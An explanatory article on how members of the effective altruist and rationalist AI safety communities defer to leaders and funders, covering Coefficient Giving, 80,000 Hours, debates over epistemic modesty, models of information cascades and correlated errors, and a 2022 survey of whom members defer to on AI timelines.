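# Deference in effective altruist and rationalist AI safety communities

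## The communities, the funders and what deferring means

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement because it is theirs, without having checked the reasons for it, as patients do with doctors. People in effective altruism and the rationalist community have often argued about it. These two movements overlap, and their members built much of the early field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The field was small and had little evidence on its main questions, and many people who entered it took their views on strategy from a few researchers, leaders and funders. Members still dispute whether this deference made the communities' views more accurate or spread a few people's errors. The answer affects major decisions, such as which AI companies to support, what to say about them in public and whether to work for them.

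### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then to do it. AFP's explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the idea to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that a person who would ruin their clothes to rescue a drowning child should also accept larger sacrifices to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 percent of their income to fight global poverty. The movement's main causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global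 catastrophic risks.

The rationalist community formed online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, largely by putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could wipe out humanity, so rationalists encountered the idea early on.

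Effective altruists came to AI safety through moral philosophy and the comparison of causes. MacAskill and others developed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. On this view, a risk of extinction matters enormously. Grantmakers used a more practical test with three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker close to the movement, argues that markets neglect AI safety because companies benefit from more capable AI immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. The effective altruist and rationalist movements now share many members and the conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority.

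### The organisations

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna describe an early conversation with Karnofsky as a turning point. He told them how cheaply iodised salt prevents intellectual disability, and they began to wonder how many similar problems existed. The foundation dates from 2011, has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own.

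Good Ventures gives through Coefficient Giving, which researches causes and recommends grants, and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that for most of its history the team worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". It began funding AI safety in 2015. Other donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025, but Good Ventures remains its main source of money.

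80,000 Hours is the central adviser for people choosing a career. It publishes research and helps people move into work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and it currently concentrates on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises the movement's conferences, supports local groups and runs the EA Forum, its main discussion site. Engagement with CEA's programmes declined in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 percent in a year, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*. LessWrong is the main discussion site for rationalists, and authors often post the same piece there and on the Forum.

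Effective Ventures was for years the legal home of much of this. It consists of two charities, one British and one American, that sponsor projects and handle their operations. An older Idealist listing, *Effective Ventures*, names nine such projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that these projects would become independent legal entities. *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* presented CEA's departure as a way to bring operations in-house, and 80,000 Hours completed the same move in May 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). The organisations still had people in common. The new boards of 80,000 Hours included a senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy, and CEA's chief operating officer sat on both boards.

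### Kinds of deference

In *Deferring* (May 2022), the EA researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two motives for deferring. In what he calls epistemic deferring, a person defers because someone else is in a better position to know. He uses "deferring to authority" for going along with a view because a formal or social arrangement calls for it.

Epistemic deference can be about what is true or what to do. Someone who takes AI risk seriously because several clever people do, without having followed the arguments, defers on what is true. Someone who follows a lawyer's advice defers on what to do. An employee who puts up a fire alarm because the boss, a client or the law requires it defers to authority, and may not believe the alarm should be there. A grantee who carries out a funder's plan while privately preferring another also defers to authority.

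Cotton-Barratt argues that on most questions one can find a person or group whose judgement, given the same facts, would be better than one's own. Epistemic deferring is therefore correct if accuracy matters above all and finding and consulting them is worth the effort. These conditions usually hold only in part, so much deference is partial too. For example, friends' advice may decide a close choice between two jobs but not overturn a clear preference. Tuna describes something like this in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview. She says that for years she did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI, and that she changed her mind because of the accumulating evidence of AI progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it. In her case a funder deferred to the people she paid, while critics of funders usually have the reverse in mind.

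He also lists ways deferring can go wrong. People may pick the wrong expert, or pick the right one and still do badly because they lack what he calls bandwidth, meaning room for context to pass back and forth. Questioning an author for three hours allows far more of it than reading the author's article and guessing what the author would advise. Deferring can slow learning, because people who act on their own models find out sooner where those models fail. It can also make people lose track of why they believe something. An employee might adopt the boss's view as a working assumption, since the boss often does know more, and later hold it as a conviction without remembering where it came from. When members of a group defer to one another, the chains of deference grow long, and nobody can easily tell how many people reached a view on their own.

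Cotton-Barratt's remedy, which surprised some readers, was for effective altruists to be more willing to ask openly for deference to authority. He argued that large projects need people who will work on a plan they only partly believe in. A movement that refuses to say so, he thought, will instead coordinate by pressing everyone towards the same beliefs, which works less well and does more damage to their thinking. One reader called the post "tone-deaf, indeed chilling" at a time when new money was arriving and the leadership was leaning towards longtermism. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wanted more of some kinds of deference and less of others, with perhaps slightly less overall. Commenters suggested that "delegating choices" would be a better name for what he meant. The suggestion has merit, because "deferring to authority" sounds like obeying whoever has power.

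The same reader gave a good example of epistemic deference. When he argued for a different way of measuring wellbeing, listeners often found his argument plausible and couldn't think of an objection, but said they would defer to GiveWell anyway.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

To avoid such confusion, members recommend keeping two beliefs on the same question. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after also giving weight to the opinions of others. Michael Aird notes in *Independent impressions* (2021) that an independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, if one knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold the view.

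Aird uses himself as an example. Judging by the arguments alone, he found it plausible that a permanent dystopia was more likely than human extinction and that the field should give such risks more priority. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk agreed, so he moved his all-things-considered view some way towards theirs and let that view guide his research and career. He would still sometimes report his own impression in discussion, labelled as such. If everybody reported only their adjusted views, people would count the same opinions more than once, and the group would end up too certain and too uniform.

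EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky proposed the name before LessWrong existed. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended the practice on LessWrong. The economist Robin Hanson liked it but raised a difficulty that nobody has fully resolved, which is that knowledge can be more or less direct. If one person looked a fact up recently and another dimly remembers looking it up, it is unclear which of them has an impression and which has a belief.

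### Savoie's post and the replies

*Deference culture in EA* (Joey Savoie, June 2022) is the best-known complaint that EA has a strong culture of deference. Savoie, who leads Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, says he often meets highly involved members who have never investigated for themselves which cause to work on or which career to choose. He offers no survey or count to support this.

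Savoie traces the movement's habit of deference to GiveWell, whose research brought in many members. GiveWell's premise is that evaluating charities is hard and rewards a full-time team. For a typical donor, deferring to that team is the best policy. Savoie thinks members kept deferring after the situation that justified it had changed.

Savoie thinks how much people should defer depends on how much they know and how much time they will spend, so he doesn't recommend more or less deference in general. A driver who has never opened the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist with thousands of hours on engines may trust the mechanic too much. In his example, John has read one book on EA and gives 10 percent of his income to GiveWell's recommended charities, which Savoie considers a good choice. Sally has led a university group, works full time at an EA organisation and knows of opportunities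 that most others have missed, yet she splits her donations evenly among the EA funds because she assumes the grantmakers know better. Savoie considers that a real loss. How much to defer also depends on the question. GiveWell's finding that malaria charities save lives cheaply is safe to defer to, while its exchange rate between extra income and lives saved depends on values, and its staff are much less sure of it.

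He summarises the test in a table, which he offers as a rough guide:

| Experience | Reasonable to defer on | Worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| One book, an hour a week or less, under a year | Which specific charities are best | Whether GiveWell is the best evaluator |
| Three books, one or two years in a local group | Which new causes deserve consideration | Which cause to focus on |
| Two years leading a group, one at an EA organisation | What a given organisation should plan | One's own ethical and epistemic trade-offs |
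| Years of full-time work and thought about the movement | How similar charities compare | The main weaknesses of current EA views |

Investigating, for Savoie, means reading the original arguments and the best critics. Asking the head of the local group is only another deferral.

In a comment under Savoie's post, Matthew Dahlhausen, who works on climate change, added that people extend the trust GiveWell has earned in global health to funds in other areas. But he estimated that GiveWell had about five times as many staff as Animal Charity Evaluators and more than ten times as many as the climate team at Founders Pledge, which also advises donors.

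Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked which other cultures Savoie was comparing EA with. He said the graduate students, law students and volunteers he had known simply announced their opinions, often without knowing why they held them. He suggested that effective altruists might defer no more than these groups did, and might just be more open about it. A commenter called Judith replied that EA defers a great deal by its own standards, whatever other groups do. Kokotajlo agreed and added that members should defer less at the margin, particularly on when advanced AI will arrive.

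Other communities may well defer more than EA does. In a separate Forum discussion, one member judged from experience that environmentalists, Unitarian Universalists and academics all do, and that LessWrong defers slightly less. Another, who had spent nine years in physics and materials science, found academia much better than EA, where they said people sometimes defer to bloggers with no expertise. These are personal impressions, and the first member admitted to conflating deference to leaders with attachment to orthodoxy.

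A commenter called oh54321 argued that wide agreement on longtermism is itself a sign of too much deference, because EA's central claims rest on moral philosophy and long-range prediction, where experts have little advantage over a bright student. *Ingroup Deference* also questions whether sharing the goal of doing the most good gives members a reason to defer to one another.

Stefan Schubert, who has researched the psychology of effective altruism, took the opposite side. He argued that people naturally overrate their own beliefs and should in general give other people's beliefs equal weight, so many effective altruists defer too little. When pressed for examples, he pointed to people working on less effective projects and to Forum critics of long-standing practices who never ask whether others have already thought them through. He conceded that anyone who found those criticisms convincing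 would see the examples differently. Savoie replied that experienced people had advised against founding both Charity Entrepreneurship and the crypto exchange FTX. The FTX example looked very different after the company collapsed five months later.

Another commenter, Emrik, showed that equal weighting can fail even between equally rational people. Suppose both start with odds of 1:6 on a claim. One finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 12 and reaches 2:1. The other finds separate evidence that multiplies them by 3 and reaches 1:2. Splitting the difference would lower the first person's confidence, even though both sets of evidence favour the claim and together give odds of 1:6 × 12 × 3, or 6:1. This calculation is valid only if the two people share a starting point and have separate evidence, and people who read the same few authors often don't have separate evidence.

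### Key dates

- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins funding AI safety.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces its grant to OpenAI.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- November 2022: FTX collapses.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development and release of models to safety measures.
- May 2024: Journalists reveal OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing employees.
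- May 2025: 80,000 Hours completes its separation from Effective Ventures.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

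## When deferring makes a group more accurate and when it does not

Savoie and Schubert disagreed about how far effective altruists should trust one another's judgement, and neither had data to settle it. Formal models can't settle it either, but they show what the answer depends on. Deferring makes a group more accurate when the people it defers to are good judges and their agreement is based on many separate judgements. It makes the group less accurate when members treat one judgement that many people have repeated as if each person had reached it separately.

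### The case for deferring

The most obvious reason to defer is division of labour. A researcher who studies how AI models might deceive their overseers has to take other people's word on chip supply and export law, and makes more progress in their own research as a result. People who have spent years on a subject usually know more about it than a newcomer can learn in a few weeks.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose every member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. Then a majority vote is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of 21 is right 97 percent of the time. But on questions that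 mislead most people, a larger vote gives a worse answer. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 21 is right about 17 percent of the time.

Averages of numerical estimates behave similarly. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) uses the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar. If the guesses scatter around the true number, the typical error of the average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guessers. Averaging ten people's guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

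Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements between two people. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Both have seen the same bill and have equally good records at mental arithmetic, so Christensen argues that the first should become much less sure of $43, and about as confident in $45 as in $43. Adam Elga reaches a similar position in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He finds it absurd that someone who favoured their own answer whenever they disagreed with a peer could conclude, after enough disagreements, that they were the better judge without ever checking who had been right.

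Thomas Kelly, who rejects the equal weighting of peers, replies that it matters how well each person reasoned. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, the bill still supports the first friend's answer. That is true but hard to apply, because the friend who made the mistake also thinks the bill supports their answer. Elga's own qualification to his view matters more for AI risk. People who disagree about a complicated question usually disagree about many related questions too, so they may never have regarded each other as peers.

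Lewis goes further than most philosophers, arguing that on almost any question a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40 percent. A stranger who knew only these two numbers, and that the pair were equally reliable, would say 60 percent, and over thousands of trees would be more accurate than either of them. So Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too. If Adam then adjusted the figure towards his own reasons, he would count them twice, because they already went into his 80 percent. When one person knows far more than the other, Lewis thinks the novice should adopt the expert's view.

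Lewis concedes in a note that plain averaging isn't quite the right rule. He borrows an example from Hal Finney in which two people each see a different one of two flipped coins. Each reports a 50 percent chance that both coins landed heads, which makes the average 50 percent. But anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so once they hear each other's reports, both can be certain that both coins landed heads.

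Rice notes in *Epistemic deference* that this kind of modesty means averaging the views of many people, while deference can mean choosing one person and following them. Lewis is therefore as much a critic of deference in effective altruism as a defender of it. He thought the EA and rationalist communities dismissed outside experts too easily while almost worshipping a few "thought leaders" of their own, and so settled on one eccentric view.

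### Objections to modesty

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* appeared within weeks of Lewis's essay in 2017 and argues against adopting modesty as a general rule. The title refers to situations in which a system stays broken because nobody who could fix it has an incentive to. Yudkowsky argues that an outsider can sometimes tell that the authorities are wrong in such cases. He had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan kept money too tight, and he attributed the bank's error partly to its governors facing few personal consequences for it.

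He also tries to show that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. As he describes it, a modest person judges their own reliability by the average for some broad class of people and ignores whatever sets them apart. Most people who are dreaming don't realise it, so a strictly modest person should think there is about a one in three chance that they are asleep. They should also believe in God, because most people do.

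Lewis puts the probability of theism at about 10 percent. He discounts the worldwide majority because most believers didn't reach their belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, because faith may have drawn them to the subject. These adjustments are sensible, but they require judging how other people came to their views, which Lewis admits begins to resemble arguing about theism itself. So he and Yudkowsky both rely on their own judgement at some point, but they disagree about how often it should override a consensus.

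Lewis appeals to track records. He says people remember the amateurs who proved the experts wrong and forget the larger number who were wrong themselves. His impression is that even the contrarians he rates highly are right more often than chance would predict but less than half the time, though he gives no count. Yudkowsky replies that he has yet to see modest people outperform anyone.

Yudkowsky defers to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. After the script failed, he became much slower to disagree with her when she had already heard his reasons. An outsider judging by reputation would have sided with him, because his record was more impressive at the time. A reader of Lewis's essay, which Lewis posted on LessWrong as Thrasymachus,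 warned against assuming that Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty.

Halstead (2021), in *Deference for Bayesians*, largely agrees with the spirit of Lewis's essay but wants to defer to experts on less. A Bayesian starts from a prior probability and revises it on any relevant evidence. Halstead argues that many experts rely too much on published studies and too little on theory and common sense, so he would trust them on what the studies found and treat that as one input among several. In January 2021, for example, the British government decided to delay second doses of Covid vaccine from three weeks to 12 so that more people could have a first dose sooner. The British Medical Association and the World Health Organization objected because the trial hadn't tested the longer gap. Halstead thought general knowledge of vaccines and the immune system made a sharp loss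 of protection very unlikely, and later evidence supported him.

Another of his examples, that leading health bodies had claimed masks didn't work, was weaker. A commenter quoted the bodies' advice, which recommended masks for infected people, so anyone who had relied on the headlines had deferred to journalists rather than to the health bodies.

Halstead and Lewis draw opposite lessons from the minimum wage. Lewis imagines a student who has just learned in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. He thinks the student is probably missing something, because economists know that argument too, and a poll of 38 of them found them fairly evenly split on whether a higher minimum would reduce low-skilled employment. Halstead thinks the introductory argument is right and that economists have come to doubt it because of weak studies. Lewis tests such claims by asking why the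 critic should be less prone to error than the experts. Halstead can answer that knowing labour economics doesn't make someone good at weighing different kinds of evidence. That answer is fair in principle, but the vaccine case supports it better, because there the evidence eventually came in.

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that people often have to defer. His main worry is that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detail that produced it, so they can't use it well or revise it correctly. Suppose someone adopts a respected researcher's view that transformative AI is ten years away, and a new model then does unexpectedly badly on long tasks. The researcher knows whether the forecast depended on long tasks, but the person who deferred doesn't and has to wait to hear what the researcher says.

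Benson-Tilsen thinks deferring also weakens the motive to look for evidence, since a person who will defer anyway has little use for what they find. People may copy a view the expert never held, because they inferred it from the expert's actions or from a position the expert took for public relations. These problems get worse when people choose whom to follow based on who already has followers.

### Information cascades

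A group of perfectly rational people can reach the wrong conclusion by deferring to one another. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee illustrated this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners initially think A is slightly more likely to be better. Each then receives a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable, but 99 favour B and one favours A. If the diner whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there, the second diner can infer that tip from the choice. The second diner's own tip favours B, so the two tips cancel out, and the slight initial preference leads the second diner to A as well. Everyone else follows, although 99 of the 100 tips favoured B.

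Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed a version that is easy to calculate. People decide in turn whether to adopt something, say a medical treatment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p. They see the choices of everyone before them but not their signals, and they make whichever choice is more likely to be correct. If both look equally good, they toss a coin.

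Let p be 0.7 and suppose the treatment is good. The first person follows their signal, so they adopt with probability 0.7. The second person can infer what the first one saw. If their own signal agrees, they choose the same, and if it conflicts, the two signals cancel and they toss the coin. So:

- both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- both reject with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
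- they split with probability 0.21

If the first two people both adopted the treatment, the third adopts it too, whatever their own signal. Two adoptions are about 3.1 times as likely if the treatment is good as if it is bad (0.595 against 0.195), while one unfavourable signal is only 2.3 times as likely if it is bad as if it is good (0.7 against 0.3). So a third person with an unfavourable signal still thinks there is a 57 percent chance that the treatment is good. Because they would have adopted either way, nobody can infer their signal from their choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position, as is everyone after them, and this pattern is called an information cascade.

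If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun falls to 0.21², or about 4.4 percent, after four people and to about 0.04 percent after ten. In the long run, about 75 percent of cascades are correct (0.595/(0.595 + 0.195)), and the rest stay wrong however many people join.

Condorcet's voters do much better with signals of the same quality:

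| Number of people | Majority is right if all vote independently | Last person is right if they choose in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 21 | 97% | 75% |

A slightly better-informed leader can make a group less accurate, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field. Suppose people choose in turn, and each can see the earlier choices. If everyone's signal is right 70 percent of the time, a second person whose signal conflicts with the first person's choice tosses a coin, and the group ends up right about 75 percent of the time. If the first person's signal is instead right 71 percent of the time, the second person follows the leader, and so does everyone after them, so the group is right only 71 percent of the time. In this example, a leader who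 speaks first must be right more than 75 percent of the time to improve the group's accuracy. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders.

Overconfident people, however, can make a group more accurate. If everyone who would otherwise toss a coin stubbornly followed their own signal, two matching choices would reflect two real signals, and the share of correct cascades would rise from 75 to 84 percent. The stubborn people would be no more accurate, but those who chose after them would learn more from their choices.

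Cascades are also fragile. A consensus of thousands may rest on little more evidence than one person's signal, so a single piece of contrary public evidence can make people use their own signals again. The fact that a consensus has lasted a long time is therefore little evidence that it is well founded.

Cascades form easily when people can see only which of a few options others chose. If people can give finely graded answers, those answers usually shift a little with their private evidence, and others can learn from the shift. Accepting a job at an AI company is closer to a yes-or-no choice, while a published probability of catastrophe is a graded answer. A group will also reach the truth eventually if some members may receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any consensus.

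Laboratory experiments support the main prediction, with some complications. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that groups of volunteers waste much of the information they receive. Individuals sometimes stick with their own signal when in theory they should follow the crowd, which helps the people who choose after them. They also fail to realise that later members of a cascade are only copying, which makes the problem worse.

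### Double counting and correlated errors

The value of an opinion as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the opinion would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose ten people endorse a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 100, and an endorsement from someone who has examined the claim has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all ten examined it separately, their endorsements multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 91 percent. If one person examined it and the other nine copied the verdict, the ten endorsements multiply the odds by only 2 and raise the probability to about 2 percent.

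Partial deference causes milder errors of the same kind. Lewis returns to Adam, who is 80 percent confident in a claim, and Beatrice, who moved from 40 percent to 60 after hearing his view. If Charlie averages their current views with his own 40 percent, he gets 60 percent, although the average of the three original views is about 53. He has counted Adam's view one and a half times, because half of it is already included in Beatrice's. In a larger group, such errors could build up into a consensus that few members would have reached alone.

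People's errors can also be correlated when nobody copies anybody, for instance because everyone has read the same books. Suppose n people each make an estimate with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

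m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent people. Adding more such people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 2 at that correlation. If the correlation were 0.1, the same twenty people would count as 6.9. A community that wants better judgement may therefore gain more from one person with a different background than from dozens who learned from the same reading list.

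Measuring ρ for a real community is hard, but a survey of whom its members defer to on AI timelines gives some indication of how concentrated their sources are. A group's accuracy also depends on who is best connected. Zollman notes that in models where people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours', the group gives extra weight to its best-connected members. Two experiments found that group estimates did drift towards those members' first guesses. When some people are more reliable than others, the group does best if they also have the most listeners. The extra weight is harmful when people gain listeners for some other reason, such as charisma or control of money.

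### When less communication helps

The models so far assume that evidence arrives whatever researchers do. In practice, researchers have to decide what to investigate, and a community can stop investigating an idea too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers who must choose between a well-understood treatment and a new one. Only work on the new treatment can show whether it is better. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it.

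The new treatment is better, but both tests give an unfavorable result. Each test has a 40 percent chance of giving such a result if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse, so the chance of two when the treatment is better is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. After all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities that the treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test.

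Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers arranged in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from each other, but they took much longer. When he compared every possible network of up to six people, sparser networks again tended to be slower and more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of bad results for the better treatment discourages only a few people, and others keep testing it.

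The researchers in Zollman's model share results rather than opinions, so strictly speaking they aren't deferring. But if people who exchange only honest evidence can agree too early, surely people who pass on conclusions can too. His later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), found that researchers with extreme initial beliefs can also keep a neglected idea from being abandoned. But when he combined extreme beliefs with limited communication, the community never reached agreement.

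Later work limits what we can conclude from this. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varied the settings of such models and found that the advantage of sparse networks often disappeared. The advantage appears mainly when learning is hard, for example because the new option is only slightly better and each experiment yields little data. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) adds that whatever keeps a community diverse can also make it slower to accept a correct theory. By 2025, Zollman himself had written that there is no general answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

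Some separation between research groups should help in AI safety because evidence is scarce and the questions are hard. But people who expect advanced AI soon have little time for slow convergence, and no arrangement in the model is both fast and reliable.

### Individual accuracy and group learning

A person who only wants to be right should often defer more than is good for the group. A commenter on the Forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives a simple model, based on simulations that he hasn't published. People guess a cow's weight one after another. Each announces a weighted average of the crowd's average so far and their own direct observation:

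guess = D × (crowd average) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

The higher the degree of deference, D, the longer the crowd takes to reach the true weight. Under the formula, if nobody defers, the average of a hundred guesses has a tenth of one person's error. If everyone after the first person sets D at 0.9, that average has about 66 percent of one person's error, because the first person's observation makes up about two thirds of the average.

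If a hundred people have each given an estimate without deferring, the next person does best by announcing something very close to their average. But the group would have done worse if the first hundred had also deferred. As with a public good, each person benefits from relying on other people's observations, but if everyone does so, the group has fewer observations to draw on. Lewis accepts this objection, writing that if everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything new or find out when the experts were wrong.

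Lewis's solution is for each person to keep two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". These correspond to the independent impression and the all-things-considered view that Aird recommends keeping separate. In the cow example, each person would announce their raw observation and then bet on the crowd's average, so neither the crowd nor the individual loses accuracy. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories because the profession needs people to test unpopular ones, but says that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. The distinction also lets people investigate ideas they think are probably wrong.

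How to use the two credences depends on the decision. A person choosing which research to pursue can reasonably follow their own impression, because the community benefits from variety in research. Someone about to take an irreversible step that affects everyone should give more weight to other people's views, especially where anyone can act alone and the unilateralist's curse applies.

Stating impressions separately from all-things-considered views prevents double counting, but the impressions still aren't independent if they all come from the same few authors. This separation also works only for what people say, and members learn much about one another from what they do. People choose jobs and award grants based on their all-things-considered views. If someone joins an AI company because a trusted adviser recommended it and doesn't mention the adviser, the next applicant will see that choice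 as another independent judgment in the company's favor.

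## Whom people in these communities defer to

The most direct evidence comes from a survey on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will become capable enough to transform the world. In October 2022, Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on the subject (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Anyone could answer, and 91 people did.

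### The timelines survey

Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, or themselves, meaning their own independent impression. They gave each of these two answers at least twice as often as any other. Next came Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone lower on the list. Clarke also weighted the answers, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but left the same names in each group.

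Cotra was best known for a 2020 report that members call "bio anchors". It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford that much computation. Some respondents named the report itself.

Several of the popular sources overlap. *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary's analysis of the responses, groups people who had written the same report or repeatedly expressed similar views in public. One group, labelled the Open Philanthropy cluster, contains Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report. Another contains Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore not have been drawing on three separate judgements. If the errors of those three correlated at 0.8, they would count as about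 1.2 independent people.

Deference may be more concentrated than these results suggest, because Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to people in the main groups. He had also expected fewer respondents to name themselves, and wondered whether people with their own view were keener to take part because having one is "cool". A commenter, jtm, replied that even anonymous respondents may not like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own, so the results might show only whom people claim to defer to. One LessWrong user said they had probably answered "inside view" when they really had confusion, doubts about other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

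Respondents relied less than Clarke expected on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and on surveys of AI researchers. He thought this was probably good, since many of the surveyed researchers gave inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, said that Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety than these respondents did, and less to Cotra.

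Ninety-one volunteers can't represent two communities, and timelines are only one question. Community members might defer to quite different people on whether to work at an AI company. The survey also recorded whom respondents ranked first, second and third, but not how much weight they gave each person's view. Someone who gave Cotra's view 90 percent of the weight and someone who gave it 30 percent could have given the same answers.

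Nobody appears to have repeated the survey or published a newer one on whom members trust about AI, although surveys after the FTX collapse asked about trust in the movement's leaders.

### Saying whose forecast it is

Clarke had launched the survey alongside a proposal, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). He suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted timelines had formed their own, and that people treated each other's figures as independent when most of what they knew came from about ten people. This would make them too sure of their dates, and groups of friends could converge on a date for no good reason. He suggested that anyone who gives a date should also say whose it is. In one of his model answers, the speaker says that the date is Cotra's and that they defer to her because nobody else appears to have thought about the question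 as much. In another, the speaker admits to having no view and not knowing whom to defer to. Clarke also suggested that anyone who asks for a date should ask how the person arrived at it.

One commenter had been asking that question for a year and rarely got an answer. The commenter also said that in 2018 over a dozen people told them AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When pressed, these people said that clever people they trusted believed it, and some of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later. The people who repeated the claim were right, but their agreement added little or no evidence beyond the word of one well-placed source.

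A harder problem is that people can defer without noticing. Another commenter pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker, who also chose which reasons to mention. Clarke answered that being convinced by an argument isn't deferring, but that is little help to someone who can't tell whether they were convinced by the argument or trusted the speaker.

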